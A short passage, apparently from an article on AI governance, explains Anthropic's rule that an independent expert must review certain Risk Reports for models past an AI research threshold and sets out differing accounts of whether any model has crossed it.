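Some outside review will become compulsory. Under Anthropic's policy, an independent expert must examine any Risk Report that covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees almost everything, and publishes its findings. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and accounts differ on whether one has. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had already crossed it. In the November filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic based its finding on future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes a filing in which the company said only that it might soon meet the threshold and had not found any current model past it. If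 Anthropic applies its finding only to future models, it could publish its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, without a compulsory review.
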